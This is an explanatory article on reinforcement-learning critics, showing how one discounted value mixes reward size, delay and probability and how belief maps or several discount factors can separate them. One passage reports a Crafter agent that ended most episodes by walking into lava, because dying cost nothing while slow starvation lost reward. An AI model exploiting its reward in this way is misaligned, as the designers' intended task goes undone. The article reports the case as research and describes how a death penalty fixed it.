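# Reward Size, Delay and Probability in a Single Discounted Value

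## What does a critic's value say about the future?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical feedback on its actions. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation in its environment (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward). Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Nobody has to supply the correct action for each state, but the agent has to discover which actions lead to more reward.

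That is hard because a good action may bring no reward for a while. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides wireless coverage and is running low on battery. It can hover above a crowd of users and collect reward now, or fly off to recharge, which collects less reward now but perhaps more over the whole mission. To compare the two, the agent needs an estimate of everything that follows from each. The critic is the part of the agent that produces this estimate, and it is usually a neural network. It takes in a state, or a state and a possible action, and outputs a single number, the value.

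### From rewards to one number

The agent's next action is step 0 and earns reward r₀, the action after that is step 1 and earns r₁, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1, 0.81 at step 2 and about 0.35 at step 10. At γ = 0.99, it would still count for about 0.90 at step 10. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect rewards sooner, and any γ below 1 keeps the total finite even if the rewards never stop.

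The discounted sum of the rewards in one actual run is the return. Returns differ from run to run, because the environment may be random and the policy may be too. The value of a state s is the average return:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

Here E stands for the average over all the runs that could start from s while the agent follows its current policy. A different policy gives a different value, even if nothing in the environment has changed. (Some authors label the first reward r₁ instead of r₀. They still count it in full, so the values come out the same.)

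The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) writes out this step in full for this formula. We can therefore reach the same number by listing the average reward at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on, then multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results. This list is the expected reward profile.

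A critic does not have to wait for a run to end before it learns. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for a state as soon as the agent has moved on to the next one. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, write the rule for a move from s to s′ with reward r as

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the update closes.

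This update rule combines a reward's size and delay into one number at every step back from the reward, without recording either separately. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of three states, X, Y and Z, and gets its only reward, 1, as it leaves Z. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, α is 1. On the first walk, only the estimate for Z changes, to 1. On the second, the estimate for Y becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, the estimate for X becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct, and further walks change nothing. The update for X used only the number 0.9 from Y, so X would also have ended up at 0.81 if a larger reward farther down a longer corridor had given Y the same 0.9.

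With random rewards, α has to be smaller. Suppose leaving Z gives a reward of 2 on half the walks and 0 on the others. With an α of 0.1, each walk moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that walk's outcome, and over many walks the estimate settles around 1. The estimates converge on the true values if the critic keeps a separate estimate for every state, the policy stays fixed, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Convergence guarantees are weaker for neural networks, and real critics make errors, but the examples below assume a critic that has learned its values perfectly.

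### Why people read critics

The same formula works for actions. The value of an action in a state is the average return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Some algorithms, such as DQN, which is well known for playing Atari games, pick the action with the highest value. In others, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy chooses the actions and the critic is used only in training, which shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

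The critic is an obvious place to look for what an agent expects and why it prefers one action to another. Towers and colleagues want such explanations because people will have to work alongside these agents. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) add in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that we have to understand how an agent perceives its environment to make sure it behaves safely.

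Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health goes up or down. They then froze the critic, changed one thing in a game state at a time, and compared the values before and after. One test used diamonds, which are of no use without an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave a higher value to the state with both the diamond and the pickaxe than to versions that lacked one or both, so it had learned more than to value diamonds alone. They also swapped the inventories of early and late game states. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late-game inventory lowered the value of both states, which fits a critic that treats a full inventory as a sign that most of the one-time rewards have already been collected.

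The critic's values also helped to explain why the agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 evaluation episodes by walking into lava. The value was negative just before 71.84% of these deaths. Lava ends the episode with no penalty, while an agent slowly dying of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 reward for each point of health, so an agent with little left to gain gets more reward by ending the episode. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent no longer did this, and it got better at the two hardest achievements. That supports their explanation, although the value was not negative before more than a quarter of the lava deaths, and some of those may have been mistakes.

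All of these findings rest on comparing one state's value with another's, or with zero. They don't show what the agent expects to happen, or when. Suppose that putting a pickaxe in the inventory, with a diamond in view, raised the value by 0.6. The reward for a diamond is 1, and Naderi and colleagues do their calculations with γ = 0.99. The rise would fit a diamond that the agent is certain to collect about 50 steps from now, but it would fit a 60% chance of collecting one at once just as well. The second possibility is plausible, since this agent got a diamond in only 35.0% of its episodes. In many environments the size of the reward is also unknown, so even more explanations would fit. Towers and colleagues make the general complaint that a single output gives only the expected total, not which rewards make it up or when they come.

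### Six futures worth 0.81

The six futures in the table are very different, and a perfect critic with γ = 0.9 gives the same value to all of them.

| Future | What the agent will receive | Calculation at γ = 0.9 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for certain, at step 2 | 1 × 0.9² | 0.81 |
| B | 2.323 for certain, at step 10 | 2.323 × 0.9¹⁰ = 2.323 × 0.3487 | 0.81 |
| C | 4.646 at step 10 with a chance of one half, otherwise nothing | ½ × 4.646 × 0.3487 | 0.81 |
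| D | 2 at step 2 with a chance of one half, otherwise nothing | ½ × 2 × 0.81 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.081 at every step from step 0 on, forever | 0.081 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.081 × 10 | 0.81 |
| F | 1.586 for certain, at step 1 or step 20 with equal chance | 1.586 × ½ × (0.9 + 0.1216) | 0.81 |

The values of A, D and E are exact, while those of B, C and F are correct to three decimal places because the rewards in the table are rounded. The reward sizes that give exactly 0.81 for B, C and F are 2.3231, 4.6461 and 1.5858, to four decimal places.

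A and B show how size and delay can be confused. Each further step reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, so a reward that comes eight steps later has to be 1/0.9⁸ = 2.323 times as large to have the same value. A reward of 1.11 at step 3 would also give that value, as would 1.23 at step 4 or a suitably larger reward at any later step. Masset and colleagues describe the same problem for an animal or a program that has learned to associate a cue with a reward. A high value for the cue could mean a small reward soon or a large one much later.

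Futures A and D have the same delay but differ in reward size and probability. Averaging multiplies size by probability, and the value depends only on the product, so a reward of 2 with a chance of one half counts the same as a certain reward of 1. B and C differ in the same way. Two futures can also differ in size, delay and probability all at once and still have the same value. Compared with A, C has a reward that is more than four times as large, is five times as far off and fails to arrive in half of all runs, yet the critic's output is still 0.81.

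The critic's value does not distinguish A, a single modest payment two steps away, from E, a tiny payment at every step forever. Without discounting, E's running total would overtake A at its thirteenth payment, at step 12, and then grow without limit. At γ = 0.9, however, the first seven payments make up just over half of E's value, and all the payments from step 50 on contribute about half of one percent.

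In F, the remaining confusion is between a known and an unknown arrival time. The agent is certain to get 1.586, but the reward may come almost at once or after a long wait. About 88% of the value comes from the early possibility, because the late one is discounted so heavily. Even somebody who knows that the reward is 1.586 and certain to arrive would get a delay of about 6.4 steps by working back from the value of 0.81. But F never gives the reward at any step from 2 to 19, and the average delay is 10.5 steps.

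### Why one number is enough to choose by

A critic's value deliberately combines reward size, delay and probability into one number. The agent's task is to get the highest average discounted return, and the value is all it needs to compare actions for that task. An action with a value of 0.81 is better than one with a value of 0.77, whatever rewards lie behind the two numbers. If one action leads to A and another to C, both have the same value, and knowing how they differ would not help the agent get a higher return. Using one number also saves computation, because the critic has to produce only one output for each state or action, and the temporal-difference rule needs only the next reward and the next value to correct it.

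This argument depends on a fixed γ. The values in the table tie at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 A is worth 0.25 and B about 0.002. The argument also depends on only the average mattering, which is true for the agent by construction but often untrue for the people responsible for it. Suppose the agent turns left, towards C, and gives up a certain and immediate 0.80 on the right. An engineer can see from the critic that the agent chose left because 0.81 is more than 0.80, but not that it passed up a sure reward for one that is ten steps away and, half the time, never comes.

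## Can the hidden expectation be recovered from one value?

An engineer could try to find the expectation behind a value of 0.81 by working back from the number, watching how the value changes as the agent continues, or running the agent in a simulation and seeing what rewards it gets. Each method gives some information, but none reliably shows what the agent learned to expect.

### Working back from the number

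The simplest case is a single reward of size m that arrives after d steps with probability p. Its value is

V = p · m · γᵈ

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log V = log p + log m + d log γ

The critic supplies V, and γ is a setting that the engineer can look up. That leaves one equation for three unknowns, so a change in one of them can always make up for a change in another. If the reward is certain, every pair with m = V/γᵈ fits, and if it has a chance of one half, m has to be twice as large. For V = 0.81 at γ = 0.9, these are some of the possibilities:

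| Delay in steps | Reward size if certain | Reward size if the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 4.65 |
| 20 | 6.66 | 13.32 |
| 50 | 157.17 | 314.33 |

Futures A to D from the previous section are four of the entries in this table.

Knowledge from outside the critic narrows the range. In the Crafter example, the engineer knows that a diamond is worth 1. If the rise of 0.6 comes from the diamond alone, the diamond is at most 50 steps away, and the agent's chance of getting it is at least 60%. Many combinations within these limits remain possible, such as an 80% chance of a diamond about 29 steps away. Knowing which rewards are common also helps. Where large rewards are rare, a high value more often means that a reward is close, though this guess will sometimes be wrong.

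The analysis so far assumes the critic has finished learning. Masset and colleagues point out that a value may also be high because the critic has encountered the reward more often. Suppose a critic starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to its target on every visit. After seven visits it has covered 52% of the original distance, so a critic with an output of 0.81 could still be learning a target of 1.55.

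With more than one reward, every future step has its own unknown average, but there is only one equation. As Towers and colleagues note, the separate averages therefore cannot be recovered from the value.

### Watching the value during a wait

If a reward is certain and nothing else arrives before it, a series of values reveals no more than a single one. Correct values satisfy V(s) = γV(s′) for each move from a state s to the next state s′, so the value grows by the factor 1/γ at every step. At γ = 0.9 that is 11.1% per step, whatever the reward's size or delay.

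Futures A and B show how little this helps. A gives a reward of 1 at step 2 and B gives a reward of 2.323 at step 10, but the critic's output in both cases is 0.81 at step 0, 0.90 at step 1 and 1.00 at step 2. The outputs differ only after the action at step 2, when A has given its reward and its value falls to 0, while B has given none and its value rises to 1.11. The engineer learns from the rise only that the reward did not come at any of the steps already passed.

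The temporal-difference rule also makes no correction during such a wait, because r + γV(s′) − V(s) is zero at every step. Masset and colleagues use this fact in their model of dopamine neurons, brain cells whose firing resembles that correction term. If value grows by a fixed factor per step, a neuron whose discount factor matches that growth signals no error at any step up to the reward.

Uncertainty changes how the value moves over time only when the agent learns something about the outcome. In future C, the agent has an even chance of receiving 4.646 at step 10. If it learns the outcome only when the reward is due, C's value follows exactly the same path as B's, rising to 2.323 at step 10. If it learns at step 4 whether the reward will come, the value at that step is either 2.469 or 0, instead of 1.235.

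If the news was about whether the reward would come at all, the engineer can infer from the jump to twice the expected value that the chance was one half. But news that the reward is twice as large, or six or seven steps closer, would cause the same jump. The engineer also still can't tell size from delay, since 2.469 could be a reward of that size right now or 4.646 in six steps. After the jump, the value again grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. The value at step 0 could not have shown that a jump was coming, because 2.469 and 0 average to 1.235.

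A missing reward can also be informative. In future F, a reward of 1.586 arrives at either step 1 or step 20, with equal probability. If it doesn't arrive at step 1, the value falls from 0.90 to 0.24. If the reward had been certain to come later, the value would have risen to 1.00 instead. The fall shows that much of the critic's earlier value came from the chance of an early reward.

Animals show a related pattern. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* (2025) describes earlier recordings of dopamine neurons in tasks where the reward came early in some trials and late in others. When every trial ended in a reward, the neurons responded less to a late reward than to an early one, presumably because the animal grew more certain that the reward was about to come. When some trials had no reward, the neurons responded more to late rewards, presumably because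 the animal had begun to suspect that it was in one of those trials. Waiting under uncertainty therefore leaves traces, but they appear during the run, after the agent has made the choice that the engineer wanted to understand. A sudden jump in a real critic's output may also just be an error.

### Running the agent forward

If the engineer has a copy of the agent and its environment, they don't need the critic. They can start the agent in the state of interest a thousand times and record each reward and when it arrives. For future C, about half the runs would give a reward of 4.646 at step 10 and the rest would give none, which would show the reward's size, delay and probability.

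Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) proposed explanations of this type in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. A user might ask an agent on a grid why it goes up then right instead of right then up. The method builds a second policy that follows the user's suggestion as far as possible, simulates both policies with a model of the environment, and describes how the consequences differ, for example whether the agent ends up in a trap.

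Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that this method needs a fully known model of the environment and covers only the most likely sequence of events. The second objection matters in a random environment. If each of ten steps goes the most likely way nine times out of ten, the whole sequence happens in only 35% of runs, and it may not include a reward that depends on a 40% chance. But van der Waa and colleagues allow for a model that a separate program learns from data, and for a map of all possible paths instead of just the most likely one, so these are limits of one version of simulation.

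A learned model makes mistakes, which can build up over a long run. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much this matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. They trained small networks to predict an agent's next five actions, giving some networks simulated runs from a learned model and others the agent's own internal computations. For agents that plan explicitly, predictions based on the agent's plans held up better than those based on simulation when they deliberately made the model worse. The results were more mixed for predicting whether the agent would step on a marked square.

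Even a perfect simulation shows only what will happen to the agent, which matches the expectation behind the critic's value only if the critic has learned correctly. Suppose the simulated runs give an average return of 0.30 while the critic's value is 0.81. The engineer then knows that the critic is wrong, but not whether its value reflects a reward that doesn't exist, too high a probability for a real one, or too short a delay. Someone would most want to know the agent's expectation in cases like these.

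### Keeping a record during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that the agent has to collect this information while it learns. They use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Each update moves that value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

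Their argument starts with a theorem about value ambiguity, which states that no general method can always work out from the finished Q-values which states and actions the agent expects to pass through. The proof is a counterexample, a small chain of decisions with no discounting in which several policies are equally good. Three rooms are enough to build such a chain. From the first room, the agent can only walk on to the second. There it can pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the run, or walk on to the third room and pick up a coin worth 1 there. Without discounting, all four Q-values are 1. An agent that always takes the near coin has the same table of values as one that always goes for the far coin, so nobody can tell from the table which coin the agent expects to get.

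One of the conference reviewers of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* objected that a single counterexample shows only that explanation after the fact fails in some cases. Yau and colleagues agreed that it can succeed in others. The example also depends on a tie. With γ = 0.9, walking on from the second room would be worth only 0.9, so the agent would prefer the near coin. Some ties survive discounting, though, because two equally long routes to the same goal have the same value at every discount factor. Yau and colleagues also found a tie in their experiments with Taxi, where the agent drives through a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger.

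Without ties, the full table of Q-values determines what an agent will do if it always picks the best action. Anyone with an accurate model of the environment can then simulate the rest. The theorem is therefore weaker than the objection from the single number, which needs no tie but assumes that the engineer sees only one value and doesn't know the environment. The theorem also covers only a critic's output values. A network's hidden layers may well contain more. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read planned box moves from inside a Sokoban agent.

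To record expectations as they form, Yau and colleagues give every state and action a belief map, H(s, a). This is a table with one entry for each state and action that the agent may reach later, and each entry is the expected number of visits, discounted by how far off they are. (The idea is closely related to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993.) The agent updates the map together with the Q-value, using the same experience:

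Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here a′ is the best action in the next state s′, according to the Q-values, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. In the corridor from the previous section, the agent walks through X, Y and Z and gets 1 for leaving Z. The finished map for X has an entry of 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.81 for Z. Multiplying each entry by the reward at that place and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 0.81, which is the value of X. If the 0.81 had come from a larger reward farther down a longer corridor, the map would have an entry for that place.

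The paper's second theorem is that multiplying the map's entries by the matching rewards and adding up the results gives the Q-value throughout training. The map and the Q-table agree in this way at first because both start at zero. If they agree before an update, the change to the map, multiplied by the rewards and added up, equals the change to the Q-value, so they still agree afterwards. The proof requires a fixed reward for each state and action. It also requires the zero start, because the map has no entry that could account for a Q-value the agent had before it learned anything.

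Agreement alone would not prove that a map is right, since many different maps multiply out to the same Q-value. This map differs from the others because it records how the Q-value was learned. A Q-value that starts at zero is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent has met in training, and the map contains those weights. This guarantee fails for deep networks, because one network learns the values, another learns the maps, and their errors need not match. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the deep network's maps were blurrier than those from tables. The researchers suspected a low learning rate or a poor mix of stored experience.

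The clearest demonstration comes from blackjack, in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Yau and colleagues trained an agent on a small, fixed and unrepresentative set of past moves. According to its belief map, taking another card with a hand of 15 always leads to a hand of 20. In the real game, if all thirteen ranks are equally likely and the hand has no ace counted as 11, only one rank in thirteen produces a 20, while seven take the hand over 21. A simulation with real cards shows the agent's hands failing in the usual variety of ways, which doesn't reveal that the agent expected a 20.

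*What Did You Think Would Happen?* gained its blackjack example after a reviewer asked how belief maps compare with simulating the agent. The reply was that simulation shows the system's true behaviour and so can't reveal what went wrong in training. The reviewer answered that the case for the maps depends on a gap between the agent's picture of the environment and the real one. Without that gap, the reviewer did not see what the maps add to simulation, which they called "a pretty easy thing to do". The reviewer granted that the blackjack example shows a gap and thought the problem probably arises in practice, but considered the example engineered and wanted evidence from realistic settings. The editors' summary of the reviews repeats this request and calls the gap a major assumption.

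The reviewer also suggested that the engineer could build the simulation from the agent's own training data, which weakens the blackjack example. If every 15 in the stored moves turned into a 20, a model that counts those moves will do the same, and simulating the agent in that model will expose the false belief. When tabular Q-learning goes over a fixed set of stored moves until its estimates settle, it learns the values that would be correct in such a model. Belief maps therefore add most when the agent has discarded its experience or has not finished learning from it. They might add even more for neural networks, which generalize from one state to others in ways that counting the data would not reproduce, but the proof no longer holds for them.

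Belief maps also take a lot of memory. A task with 500 states and six actions has 3,000 Q-values, and storing a map for each one takes nine million entries in total. Towers and colleagues note that nobody has shown the approach to work in complex environments.

Ruggeri and colleagues also point out that the maps are discounted sums over the whole future and leave out time, so a reader can't tell from them when a reward will come. The entries are not probabilities either, since a discounted sum of this type can be larger than 1, as Chung and colleagues note. At γ = 0.9, a place that the agent visits at every step forever would get an entry of 10. A belief map separates the size of a reward from its delay and probability, because it lists the places where rewards come from, but it still mixes delay with probability. An entry of 0.81 fits both a place that the agent is certain to reach in two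 steps and a place that it has a 90% chance of reaching in one.

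## How does a second discount factor separate size from delay?

A single value gives one equation for three unknowns, the reward's size, delay and probability. A critic that also values the same future at a second discount factor gives another equation. In a neural network, this requires only one more head, an output layer that has its own discount factor and shares the layers below it with the other heads. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built such a network for Atari games in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Ten years earlier, in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had modelled an animal as many small learners that each have their own discount factor and vote on actions. They wanted to explain why animals discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, a pattern that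 appears when many exponential discount curves are averaged.

### Solving for the delay

Suppose again that the future holds a single reward of size m, which arrives after d steps with probability p. Its values at the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ are

V₁ = p · m · γ₁ᵈ and V₂ = p · m · γ₂ᵈ

Dividing one by the other cancels both the size and the probability, which leaves V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives the delay, and putting the delay back into either equation gives the product of probability and size:

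d = ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

p · m = V₁/γ₁ᵈ

In *The Gamma-Ensemble*, Reinke (2018) proves this formula for tasks without randomness in which only reaching a goal earns a reward. The thesis also counts the action that earns the reward, so its result is larger by 1. The derivation still holds when the reward is uncertain, because p multiplies both values.

All six futures from the first section have a value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 most of them come apart:

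| Future | What the agent will receive | Value at γ = 0.5 | Delay from the formula | p · m from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at step 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.323 at step 10 | 0.0023 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| C | 4.646 at step 10, with a chance of one half | 0.0023 | 10.0 | 2.32 |
| D | 2 at step 2, with a chance of one half | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.081 at every step | 0.162 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
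| F | 1.586 at step 1 or step 20, with equal chance | 0.396 | 1.2 | 0.92 |

For A, the ratio of the values is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24. The ratio of the discount factors is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and 3.24 is 1.8², so the delay is 2. For B, the ratio of the values is about 357, which is 1.8¹⁰, so the delay is 10. The formula gives the correct delay for A, B, C and D, but it can't distinguish A from D or B from C, and neither could any other discount factor.

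If the engineer knows the reward's size, however, p · m also gives the probability. In the Crafter example, a guaranteed diamond 50 steps away and a 60% chance of one right now both raise the value by about 0.6 at γ = 0.99. A head with γ = 0.9 would show a rise of about 0.005 for the guaranteed diamond and 0.6 for the 60% chance.

Multiplying every reward by the same number multiplies both values by that number, so their ratio and the calculated delay stay the same. An engineer can therefore calculate the delay without knowing the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the calculated delay, because in a run that never ends it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value, which is much more at high discount factors. For example, an extra 0.01 at every step would raise future A's value from 0.81 to 0.91 at a discount factor of 0.9, and from 0.98 to 1.98 at 0.99. The formula would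 then give a delay of 8.2 steps instead of 2. If the engineer knows the constant, they can subtract its contribution from each value first.

### When two values mislead

The last two rows of the table are wrong because neither E nor F consists of one reward at one step. Treating F as a single reward gives a size of 0.92 and a delay of 1.2 steps, which leaves out the possible reward at step 20. A fractional delay is a hint of this mistake, since rewards arrive at whole steps, but small errors in a real critic would also produce fractions, so the two values aren't enough to detect it reliably.

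A third discount factor shows the misfit. A reward of 0.92 at a delay of 1.2 steps should be worth 0.91 at γ = 0.99, but F is worth 1.43. For E, the predicted value is 1.05 and the actual value is 8.1. Reinke uses a variant of this idea, calculating the delay from each neighbouring pair of discount factors and comparing the results. For A, the pairs 0.5 with 0.9 and 0.9 with 0.99 both give 2 steps, but for F they give 1.2 and 6.0 steps.

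### The value as a power series

To find out how many discount factors are enough in general, it helps to treat the value as a function of γ. If eₜ is the average reward at step t, then

V(γ) = e₀ + e₁γ + e₂γ² + e₃γ³ + …

This is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected reward profile. An ordinary critic gives one point on this curve, and each additional head gives another. The whole curve would determine the profile, since its height at γ = 0 is e₀, its slope there is e₁, and higher derivatives there give the later entries.

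The same idea exists for continuous time, where the Laplace transform plays the role of the power series. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* describes a model that learns how one event predicts another at many decay rates at once. After long training, its output is the probability that the second event follows, multiplied by the Laplace transform of the delay between them. The transform contains the complete distribution of delays. The probability can be separated from it because each event counts as 1, so there is no unknown size.

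If only a few points on the curve are known, two different profiles may agree at all of them. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive values of γ at which the two curves meet is at most the number of sign changes in the entry-by-entry differences between the profiles, ignoring zeros. *Real zeroes of random polynomials, II* (2016) states the rule for power series, so the rule also covers rewards that never stop, as long as the sums converge.

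Albouy and Fu (2013) give a short proof in *Some remarks about Descartes' rule of signs*. They divide the difference between the two curves by a suitable power of γ and differentiate the result. This reverses the signs of all the terms before a chosen point and keeps the signs after it, which removes one sign change. The derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. If the difference starts with k sign changes, k rounds leave a function with no sign changes and therefore no zeros, so the difference has at most k zeros.

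A and B differ by a gain at step 2 and a larger loss at step 10. That is one sign change, so they can have the same value at only one discount factor, which is 0.9. The same is true of any single early reward and any single late one, so any second discount factor will separate them. Reinke gives the point at which they tie. If an early reward of size a arrives at step i and a later one of size b at step j, the tie is at

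γ = (a/b)^(1/(j − i))

Below this γ the early reward is worth more, and above it the late one is.

The choice of the second factor matters for A and F. F has more reward at step 1, A has more at step 2, and F has more at step 20, so the difference between them changes sign twice. Their value curves meet at discount factors of 0.9 and about 0.806, and at the latter both futures are worth 0.65. An engineer with heads at only these two factors would mistake F for a certain reward of 1 at step 2. By Descartes' rule, two sign changes allow at most two crossings, so any third factor would distinguish them.

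No choice of discount factors avoids such coincidences. Albouy and Fu prove that for any k positive numbers and any pattern of signs with k changes, there are coefficients for which the curve is zero at exactly those numbers. So whatever discount factors a critic uses, two different profiles have the same values at all of them. Adding heads only limits this ambiguity to more complicated profiles.

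### How many values does a profile need?

A future with K separate rewards has 2K unknowns, which are the K delays and the K expected sizes. If two such futures differ, their difference has at most 2K entries and therefore at most 2K − 1 sign changes. So values at any 2K different discount factors are enough to tell them apart, provided the engineer knows there are at most K rewards. With one value fewer, some pairs of futures could not be told apart.

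Finding the rewards is simplest if the discount factors are successive powers of one number. The method goes back to the French engineer Gaspard de Prony. Josz, Lasserre and Mourrain (2017), in *Sparse polynomial interpolation*, describe how it recovers a polynomial with r terms from 2r values. Applied to F, which has two possible arrival times, it needs four:

| Discount factor | Value of F |
|---|---|
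| 0.9 | 0.8100 |
| 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.6540 |
| 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.5794 |
| 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.5204 |

A reward at step d loses the same share of its weight from each row to the next, because the weight is multiplied by z = 0.9ᵈ each time. When there are two rewards, with factors z₁ and z₂, every value in the list follows from the previous two:

next value = (z₁ + z₂) × last value − z₁z₂ × value before that

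The third and fourth rows give two equations of this type, which the engineer solves to get z₁ + z₂ = 1.0216 and z₁z₂ = 0.1094, so z₁ and z₂ are 0.9 and 0.1216. Since 0.9 = 0.9¹ and 0.1216 = 0.9²⁰, the rewards come at steps 1 and 20. The first two rows then give an expected reward of 0.793 at each step, which is half of 1.586.

This works only with very accurate values. If the engineer rounds the four values to two decimal places, the early reward still appears at about step 1, but the late one moves from step 20 to step 31. *Modifications of Prony's Method for the Recovery and Sparse Approximation* (2020) describes this numerical instability as inherent in the approach and mentions algorithms designed to cope with it. In one of two sets of experiments by Josz and colleagues, adding an optimization step before Prony's method seemed to help with noise but required more computation. In the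 other set, the method did about equally well with and without that step.

If the engineer doesn't know how many rewards to expect but knows that none come after the first n steps, n values determine the whole profile. Each value is a weighted sum of the same n unknown averages, and Reinke writes these sums as a matrix multiplication,

V = G × h

Here h is the list of expected rewards and V is the list of values. Each row of G contains 1, γ, γ² and so on for one discount factor. If all the discount factors are different, G has an inverse, and h = G⁻¹ × V.

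In practice, inverting G soon becomes unreliable as profiles get longer. Reinke computed the correct values for profiles of 10, 20 and 30 steps with rewards only near the end, using discount factors evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and then tried to recover the profiles from those values. At 30 steps the recovered rewards were far off even with enough discount factors, because inverting G magnified tiny rounding errors in the values. Errors were also large when there were five fewer discount factors than steps. Many tasks run for hundreds or thousands of steps, so a few heads can give a rough idea of when rewards come but can't recover the full profile.

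### The mean arrival time

One such rough summary has an exact meaning for any profile. Let V′(γ) be the slope of the value curve at γ. Differentiating the power series term by term gives

γV′(γ)/V(γ) = (Σ t · eₜγᵗ) / (Σ eₜγᵗ)

The right-hand side is the discount-weighted mean arrival time, which is the average of the steps at which rewards arrive, each weighted by its share of the value. Bond traders call the same average "duration". It is always 2 steps for A and 10 for B. For F it rises from 1.0 step at γ = 0.5 to 3.3 at γ = 0.9 and 9.6 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches the plain average of 10.5 steps as γ approaches 1.

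The mean arrival time is the slope of ln V plotted against ln γ, and the two-factor formula gives the slope of a straight line between two points on that plot. When there are several rewards, the formula therefore gives an average of the mean arrival times for all the discount factors between those two points. For F, it gives 1.2 steps, which lies between the mean arrival times of 1.0 and 3.3. This is a poor estimate of when the reward will come, but it describes fairly well which part of the future matters at those discount factors.

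If no expected reward is negative, the mean arrival time rises with γ unless all the reward arrives at the same step, because a higher γ gives later steps more weight. Comparing neighbouring pairs is therefore a reliable test, at least for a perfect critic. If two pairs give the same delay, there is only one arrival time.

This interpretation fails when there are losses, because some of the weights become negative and the result is no longer a meaningful average. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 now and gains 1 at step 10. At γ = 0.9 the mean arrival time is about 23 steps, although nothing happens after step 10. If the agent instead gains 1 at step 2 and loses 1 at step 10, the mean is about −4 steps. The two-factor formula may also have no answer. The first example has a negative value at γ = 0.5 and a positive value at γ = 0.9, so the ratio of the two values is negative and has no real logarithm.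 The Crafter agent would often have this problem, since it loses 0.1 for every point of health lost.

### How errors in the values affect the delay

Even for a single reward, the formula is only as good as the critic's values. If the ratio V₁/V₂ is too large by a fraction ε, the delay comes out too long by

ln(1 + ε) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

A 5% error in the ratio shifts the estimated delay by about 1.2 steps when the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.95, and by about 7 steps when they are 0.997 and 0.99. The shift is the same whether the reward is 5 steps away or 500, so the closer pair could easily give a misleading delay for a reward that is about to arrive. The error cancels if both heads overestimate by the same percentage, and heads that share most of their network may well make similar errors.

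Discount factors that are far apart reduce the effect of a given percentage error but make large percentage errors more likely. With 0.9 and 0.5, the same 5% error would shift the estimated delay by less than a tenth of a step. But future B is worth only 0.0023 at γ = 0.5. If that head's output were too high by 0.01, the formula would place B's reward at about step 7 instead of step 10. If it were too low by 0.01, the value would be negative and the formula would give no answer. A low discount factor is useful for near rewards, but distant ones need at least two high factors.

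It might also help to train a head on the difference between two values. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, do this with a variant of temporal-difference learning. For neighbouring discount factors γ₁ > γ₂, the difference W = V₁ − V₂ satisfies

W(s) = E[(γ₁ − γ₂)V₂(s′) + γ₁W(s′)]

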